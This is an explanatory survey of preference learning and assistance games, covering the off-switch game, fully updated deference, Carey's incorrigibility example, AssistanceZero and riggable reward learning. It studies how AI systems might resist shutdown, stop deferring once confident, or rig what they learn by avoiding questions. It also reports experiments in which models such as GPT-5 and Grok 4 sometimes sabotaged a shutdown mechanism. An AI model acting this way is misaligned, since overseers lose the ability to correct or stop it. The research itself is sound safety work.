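The system could also ask people what they want. But an answer is another piece of behaviour, and someone who chooses perversely might answer the same way. To learn from answers, the system must assume that people generally report what they want. That assumption is good for simple questions, such as what someone wants for lunch. It is weaker when answers change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note they sometimes do, or when the person can see only part of what they are judging.

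Instructions raise the same issue. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes a revision of the company's public guidance on how its models should behave. Within limits that OpenAI sets, the guidance treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a sensible one, but it doesn't settle every case. If someone asks on Sunday for help eating less pizza and on Thursday for a pizza, both instructions are clear, and the system still has to infer which one reflects the person's preference.

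Finally, a system might examine the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win the money, or to flatter Bob by losing to him. If an observer could read her reasoning and see that she had estimated her chances from the cards, that would suggest she wanted the money. But the observer would have to know which of her brain states represented "chance of winning", and working that out also takes interpretation.

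Preference learning can still work. A modest assumption, such as a positive β, rules out the most absurd candidates. But no record of behaviour, however long, can confirm that assumption, so the designer has to justify it in some other way.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any workable assumption will be somewhat wrong. Inference would still be safe if small errors in the model of the person led only to small errors in the reward function, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

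In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the most common models of human behaviour, which treat people as optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove a bad worst case: when actions vary continuously, someone can differ from the assumed model by as little as one likes and still mislead the system badly. But that person's behaviour has to be odd at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, they prove that

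expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, and c is larger when choices respond more sharply to reward. The condition roughly excludes people who turn away from an option and then back to it as its reward steadily rises.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from the way people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players, then moved the system's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

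The result is encouraging, but the reward function in this test had only one unknown number, and the researchers knew its true value. D also has to be calculated at the person's true reward function, so a designer who doesn't know what the person wants can't calculate it or tell whether the bound is tight or useless. For the perverse burger lover, D is large, about 1.5, even though the model predicts the lunch orders perfectly.

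Common human failings can lead a system to infer the wrong preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, because the better one is too far away for them to notice. A system that assumes Boltzmann-rationality will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good. In simulations, using the wrong model of the person hurt inference much more than the irrationality itself did. When the system had the right model of the irrationality, irrational behaviour was sometimes more informative than rational behaviour.

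The system can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the person likes burgers best, but the canteen has sold out, so they take a salad. A system that assumes burgers were available will take this as evidence that they prefer salad. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) identifies this as the most extreme case, in which the system moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options do less harm, so a designer who is unsure what was available can try to make the safer assumption.

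### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something for its consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show how harmful this confusion can be. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step. It then reaches a preparatory state worth −1, from which it can move to a goal worth M before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

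Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the preparatory state a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this function, the full cycle earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the preparatory state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently and earns a true average of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Potential shaping would have been harmless here, because it gives a bonus for entering a state but not for remaining in it.

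The standard way of learning from comparisons can produce this kind of error. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they tend to consider what will happen after each clip ends, but the usual formula treats their choice as depending only on rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues analyse comparisons between single steps from the same state. With unlimited data that connects all the states, the learned reward for a state equals the total future reward the person expects from it, plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of present and future reward.

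Something similar happened in practice in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It is unclear how common the problem is outside games. The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems.

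### Change or noise

The lunch orders also don't show whether the burger on the third day was a slip or the start of a new preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this question with a more serious choice in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, and decided who should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled.

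The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

The instability made choices harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse with time since training in three of the four tests.

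When people's answers change, the right response depends on why. Participants with steadier answers came to rely on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been tired, in which case the system should give more weight to their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone, even over several sessions, could not show which explanation was correct for an individual. A model that pools all the sessions avoids the question, but it may wrongly treat someone as nearly indifferent if they firmly picked patient A in the early sessions and patient B in the later ones.

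Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons. This should help, provided that people know why they changed their minds and report it accurately.

### Training people to fit the model

Most of this research adjusts the model to fit people, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to judge the way a model assumes they do. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. In one illustration, the reward is −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. The vehicle collects more coins in the first clip and heads more efficiently for the goal in the second. People who judge by *partial return*, the reward within the clip, prefer the first clip, while people who judge by *regret*, how far the vehicle's decisions depart from the best possible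 ones, prefer the second.

All participants first learned the scoring rule, so the researchers knew the true reward function. They then tried to influence the answers in three ways, by displaying each clip's partial return or regret, by teaching people to calculate it, or by changing only the wording of the question. For example, "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In one version of the wording experiment, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, and the researchers added a third target, the *change in expected return*, which accounts for where the vehicle ends up.

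| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Answers fitted the target better | Learned reward function improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
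| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New wording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New wording, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The groups were small after the first experiment, and the last column reflects the researchers' reading of performance curves, without a significance test. Displaying the number also requires knowing the reward function, so it can't be done in practice. Still, training clearly changed people's answers when the task stayed the same. In the new task, regret training did not change the answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired people out. The question worded to encourage people to judge by change in expected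 return instead significantly shifted their answers towards regret.

Training people can reduce the mismatch between the model and the way they answer, but answers that fit the model better are not always more informative. People trained on partial return followed the model more closely, yet the system learned a worse reward function from them than from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return leaving the reward function poorly identified.

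The other problem is that these participants were applying a scoring rule the researchers had taught them and had no preferences of their own about coins and delivery vehicles. With real preferences there is no answer key, so a researcher could confirm that people's answers had changed but not that their preferences had stayed the same. Training also works only for people who know they are giving feedback. An assistant like Coco learns from people closing pop-ups in the middle of other work, and nobody has taught them to do that according to a formula.

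## Whether uncertainty about preferences makes a system defer

If behaviour never fully settles what a person wants, a system that learns from behaviour should remain uncertain about it. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley argue that this uncertainty can make the system safe. A system that maximises a fixed reward function has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it collects no more reward once it is off. But suppose the system's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, and it is unsure what they are. If the person tries to switch it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something the person doesn't want, so allowing the shutdown serves its objective.

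### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a formal model of this situation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person and a system act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the system starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both players try to maximise the expected return:

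E[Σₜ γ^(t−1) R(sₜ, person's action, system's action; θ)]

Researchers also call this model *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone who acts as if they were alone. In an assistance game, the person can choose actions that teach the system, and the system can ask a question or wait until it has learned more.

The return depends on θ, not on people's approval as in RLHF, so making a bad result look good does not increase the return. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive people.

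### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision in a very small assistance game. The system is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the system off.

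Suppose the system assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The off-switch theorem extends this to any belief about U. If the person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, every negative outcome becomes 0, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the larger of E[U] and 0, and it is strictly greater than both if the system assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

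Asking first still has a higher expected value when the system is confident, but the advantage can be very small. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want the hotel. Booking immediately yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5.

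The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The person knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly, asking does not reduce the payoff, and the person's decision is the only further evidence about U. The system must also treat that decision as a response to U. If it instead treats the decision as a random event that stops it 40% of the time, waiting has an expected value of only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 2 for acting.

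### When the person makes mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, they allow 60% of the good actions and 40% of the bad ones. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting, so it no longer has an advantage.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula for any belief and any rate of error. In this example, if the system's confidence that the action is good is p and the person's error rate is e, the formula reduces to:

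- acting yields 10(2p − 1)
- waiting yields 10(p − e)

Waiting is better than acting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the system is (e < 1 − p).

| System's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for an infallible person | Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

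Learning can therefore make a system less deferential. As the system watches the person and becomes more confident, the lower rows of the table apply. At 95% confidence, it does better by ignoring the person, even though the person is as reliable as before.

Sometimes a system is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the system's confidence may be unjustified. If only 70% of the actions it rates at 95% are really good, acting yields 4 on average, while waiting would have yielded 6. The overconfident system makes more mistakes and also takes away the person's chance to stop them.

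In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty about human preferences matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of deference by making the system as uncertain as possible.

A fixed error rate is also a simplification, since people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the Boltzmann formula. If the system's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

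Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the increase in the probability that the person allows the action per unit of value. A correction is a decision that goes against the system's best guess. The first term is large when the system is uncertain and the person's decisions respond sharply to U. The second term is the loss from corrections unrelated to U.

The system can also mishear the person's answer. Neth considers a noisy channel that sometimes turns Alice's "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. In the hotel example, if this happens with probability e, asking has an expected value of 40.5 − 41e. The assistant does better by booking without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2% of her answers.

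Neth also doubts that every system would value learning. The theorem assumes a system that maximises expected value, but a designer might prefer one that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such a system can prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading.

### The off-switch game with learned preferences

The original game gives the system a belief about U but leaves out how the system acquired it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player. Here the message is a set of the person's choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter they prefer. The system uses these choices to estimate how much the person would like any amount of butter. It then considers a new recipe and decides whether to use it, keep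 the old one or let the person choose.

The results largely agree with the original theorem:

| | System is certain about the person's utility | System is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses perfectly | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always best |
| Person makes random mistakes | Deferring is never best | It depends on the uncertainty and the mistakes |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the system learned from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only its best estimate of the person's taste never deferred. Three versions that kept a range of possible tastes sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though two of them used approximations.

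Ordinary neural networks produce single estimates of this kind, so Benavoli and colleagues advise against building such systems on models that don't measure their own uncertainty. The advice applies to the usual reward model in RLHF, which gives each answer one score. They also find that if communication carries a penalty, a system without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. Their proofs assume that the person and the system both know the system's starting beliefs, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

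The way developers collect preferences can make the problem worse. In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who must choose between two answers they can't rank. If shown the same pair again, the person may choose the other answer. The system treats the reversal as a mistake, infers that the person is unreliable, and so has less reason to defer to them. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this.

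### Fully updated deference

Over a longer period, the system could instead learn what it can from the person and then stop deferring. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this as the problem of *fully updated deference*. If the person's decisions contain enough information to make waiting worthwhile, the system may do even better by observing the person until it has nothing left to learn, after which it has no reason to wait.

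This could happen in the original example. With 60% confidence and a person who errs 10% of the time, waiting yields 5. If the system could instead disable its switch, study the person's past behaviour and reach the right answer 95% of the time, it would get 10 × (0.6 − 0.05) = 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create such an incentive.

The problem is most serious when the system gives no probability to an important possibility. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is programmed to optimise human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about that. But if it gives no probability to people not wanting paperclips, no objection will stop it from making them.

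Defenders of assistance games can reply that this is a problem with the system's starting beliefs. If these include the person's real reward function, and behaviour is enough to identify it, a fully updated system will pursue what the person wants. The person will then have much less to correct, although they may still know a fact about the world that is not available to the system. The reply is sound, but it makes safety depend on starting beliefs that nobody yet knows how to write down.

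Slow learning may not give designers time to find errors. A system that can predict its final estimate can act on that prediction immediately, and it may resist being switched off before it finishes learning.

Uncertainty that the system can never resolve does not make it defer either. The perverse burger lover, who tends to pick the lunch they like less, behaves exactly like a salad lover. A system that considers perverse and ordinary people equally likely learns nothing when someone presses the off switch, because a perverse person would press it to stop a good action. It expects the person to be wrong half the time, so waiting yields 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1, compared with 2 for acting. The system defers only if the person's decisions can reduce its uncertainty, and it may stop deferring once they have.

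### Faults in the system's assumptions

People want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong with the system. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the incentive to defer can fail in those cases. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows the risky action's value and can give instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system values the risky action at 2 or 54.

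A faulty system prefers the risky action in either case. It is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but no instruction can change its decision. The disaster happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the rest of the game. An off switch doesn't help, because the system has no reason to obey it. Carey notes that the theorems don't apply here because they assume the system updates correctly towards the truth.

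One possible remedy, proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, is a trial period in which the system obeys every order and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey's counterexample is a system that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then always takes the bad action.

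If the programmers make the system obey the shutdown command whatever it has learned, the person's expected result rises to 0.9, because the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. But if the system can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the faulty version will do so. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

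A system can also be impossible to correct even when its code has no bugs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a system that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants A and puts a block at the side. If the system assumes that the person acts as if alone, it expects this action with probability 1 if the person wants A and 1/2 if the person wants B. Its belief in A therefore rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b was below 1/3, the new belief is still below 1/2, so the system puts a block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the system adds one at the side, which also completes B.

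Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the system treat people's actions as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by putting a block on top, so someone who puts a block at the side must want A. They prove that this works in a single step for games where both players can work out which action signals which goal. Other researchers have objected that people may not choose their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the system still becomes more responsive to what people do.

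More recent proposals often build deference in directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty:

- Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has the system pursue the reward it predicts it would get if it could block updates to its goal at no cost. Actually blocking them then gains it nothing.
- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from the task and proves that violations grow in proportion to the errors in the learned system. Designers can reduce them by choosing larger safety margins.
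- Benavoli and colleagues, in their follow-up, give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of value from the task can outweigh it.

With these designs, a person's trust would depend on the safety rule working as intended, and no longer on the system's uncertainty about preferences.

### When the system knows things the person does not

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system has obtained code to delete a person's files. The system knows only whether the code is for the old or the new version of the computer's operating system, and the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

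| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks permission without saying which code it has, the person should refuse if they have the old version and agree if they have the new one. This yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the system to run old-version code without asking, which happens half the time, and to ask only about new-version code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

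One remedy is for the system to tell the person which code it has. The person can then allow only matching code, which yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the system can pass on everything it has observed, leaving the decision to the person is always at least as good as any other plan. But in some games, a partial remedy, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the best plan less deferential. The full remedy also requires the system to report accurately, and other work on assistance games has found that a system can have an incentive to interfere with what the person observes.

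### AssistanceZero

All these games are tiny, and for years it was unclear whether anyone could solve a realistic one. The system has to plan while tracking every possible θ, which quickly becomes too much to compute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee for games that repeat over many rounds. Their average result approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would achieve. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

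Laidlaw and colleagues instead tested what works in practice. They built a game based on Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct block adds 1 point to the score, and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the problem into prediction and planning:

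1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next.
2. A search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves.
3. The assistant makes the move that looks best, and the network trains on the results.

The assistant trained with a simulated person based on 18 recorded building sessions with five people. The researchers compared the assistant with a pretrained model, which continues the building when it can predict the person's next move, and with a version of that model trained further to imitate an expert assistant. Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants, and rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

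| Assistant | Share of the house it built (simulation) | Building actions by the simulated person | Helpfulness rating from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Imitating an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed other incorrect blocks itself.

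This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of possible goals, but weaker evidence that they beat other ways of training an assistant. The imitating model learned from only about nine sessions with an expert, while AssistanceZero could practise at length with access to the correct score. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include full RLHF, because it would have required people to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

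The experiment leaves most questions about trust untested. The game has no off switch, and the worst the assistant can do is misplace or break blocks. Its starting beliefs were also about right, because the training and test houses came from the same collection. Carey's objection is about a system whose assumptions are wrong, and the problem of fully updated deference is about one that has stopped learning from corrections. Participants' ratings of how helpful the assistant was don't show how it would behave in either case.

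In an attempt to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. This small change to the reward is enough to remove the shared objective on which the argument for deference depends.

### Asking questions in language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask questions. It would have less incentive to deceive the simulated person, because the judge would have access to the real task. But the judge's verdict would replace θ, so any error in it would carry over to the assistant's objective.

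*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to deciding when to ask for clarification. Its assistant, REVOIR, represents possible intentions in ordinary language and compares the value of an answer with the drawbacks of asking. The researchers tested it with simulated users that differed from its model of the user, which is more realistic than giving it a perfect model.

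Ordinary language models don't reliably ask clarifying questions unprompted. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families part of a person's goal in a block-stacking task, along with the person's plan. In one case, a model knew that the person wanted block 5 on block 1, but not that they wanted block 3 on block 4 and to end up holding block 2. None of the models asked a question, and on average they identified the complete goal in well under half of the cases. However, the prompt told the models to answer in a single attempt, which gave them little encouragement to ask.

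Some models have also resisted being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions.

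## How a system can steer what it learns

A system that asks questions decides whom to ask, when and about what. These decisions affect the answers, and so can affect which reward function the system learns. Armstrong and colleagues worked out when a reward-maximising system benefits from steering the result. It can do this without lying, threatening anyone or altering its own reward mechanism.

### A child asks about a career

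Their running example is a child undecided between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The child will ask one parent and adopt whatever that parent recommends. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. The child stands for the system, and the parents stand for the people it learns from.

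Suppose the child knows that both parents favour the same career, but not which one. Asking either parent reveals the answer, which the child cannot change.

If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career, and a child who wants the most reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues say that this is not really learning. The food-ordering system does the same thing with one person by asking about dinner on Thursdays, when the person is tired, instead of Sundays.

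Finally, suppose each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other parent. The child then can't expect to gain by choosing which parent to ask. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the career still depends on whom the child asked.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The formal definitions use complete histories. A history h contains everything the system does and observes, and the learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. Averaging over the histories that a policy π could produce gives

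expected reward function under π = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so an even mixture of the two career functions gives a reward of 5.5. A learning process is *riggable* if this expected reward function depends on the policy. It is *unriggable* if every policy gives the same expected reward function from every point in the interaction onwards.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that

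P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The system's actions can affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which reward function belongs to that environment.

| What the child knows | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
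| The answers are independent | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row shows that the reverse is not true. Suppose that in one family the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, her answer makes the child certain of the banker function, so a fixed rule would have to link this family to banking. If the child asks the father, the rule would have to link the same family to medicine. No fixed rule can do both, so the process is influenceable.

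In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested thinking of the difference between uninfluenceable and unriggable learning in terms of treatment effects. A drug can have no average effect because it does nothing to anyone, or because it helps some patients as much as it harms others. Similarly, a system's choices never change the reward function if learning is uninfluenceable, but they can change it in ways that cancel out on average if learning is only unriggable.

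*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the work on riggability, connects riggability to the ordinary rule that, before looking at evidence, nobody can expect it to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose a coin toss determines the reward function. A system that looks at the coin will become certain of one function, but beforehand it gives each a probability of one half. If the system instead turns the coin to heads, it knows in advance which function it will become certain of, which breaks the rule.

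Real procedures can have this fault without looking suspicious. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter. The bot checks for this right by asking for a password, so it can earn more reward by telling users the password.

### What happened on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a simulation. The system starts on a grid with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The father is one square to the west, and the mother is two squares to the east. Taking the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, taking the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until the system asks a parent, it weights each function at one half.

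The researchers ran a standard trial-and-error learning method 1,000 times for each setup. They compared the ordinary system with one that always treats the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it has asked her. They used the mother's answer to calculate the true reward.

| What the system knows | What the ordinary system does | Reward on its own count | True reward | Reward of the comparison system |
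|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the system asks the mother a pointless question, since it can already predict her answer. It asks because the learning rule gives full weight to the banker function only after she has answered. The system therefore takes five moves to visit her and reach the money, when one move would be enough.

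In the second row, the system avoids asking. Either parent would say "doctor", and it could then earn at most 1. By not asking, it keeps half its weight on the banker function and values the money at 5, minus 0.1 for the move. The true reward function is the doctor's, so its actual reward is −0.1, the penalty for the move.

*Learning and manipulating learning* shows how a reasonable-looking threshold can create the same incentive. A system must ask two guards, one of whom always lies, whether people want cake or death. It will accept a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that this guard is honest. If it is 98% sure that one guard is honest, and that guard will probably say "cake" but death is easier to provide, the system gains by staying at 98%.

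The third row is harder to judge. The system asks the father because he is closer, which saves two moves. When the parents disagree, it follows the wrong answer and earns −0.3, which brings the true average down to 2.45. But his answer is wrong only because the researchers decided that the mother's counts. If a designer didn't mind which parent the system asked, asking the nearer one would be sensible.

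These toy problems show that avoiding a question can be the best policy for a system that already knows the answer, but they can't show how often a deployed system would behave this way.

### An unriggable process that is still reversed

Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a system about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it is supposed to earn a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it earns the reward if the opposing side wins.

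The process is unriggable because white and black are equally likely to be the side whose win earns reward, whether or not the system reverses the reward. But losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the system reverses the reward and then tries to lose. The definition of unriggability considers only the average reward function, which doesn't show the connection between the side the system plays and the side whose win earns reward.

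Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This sounds more reassuring than it is, because the equivalent process can involve reward functions that nobody proposed. For the child with independent parents, a family in which both favour banking has to correspond to

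1.5 × banker function − 0.5 × doctor function

and a family that disagrees corresponds to an even mixture. Once the mother recommends banking, these two families are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker function. The mathematics works, but half a point against the doctor function was never part of either parent's advice.

### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable learning can also lead a system to do something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. In the example of the child whose mother says "banker" and whose father says "doctor", if asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either function, a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Whichever career is right, the child should ask the father. But asking the mother leads to 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 as a doctor, so a child who maximises reward asks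 the mother.

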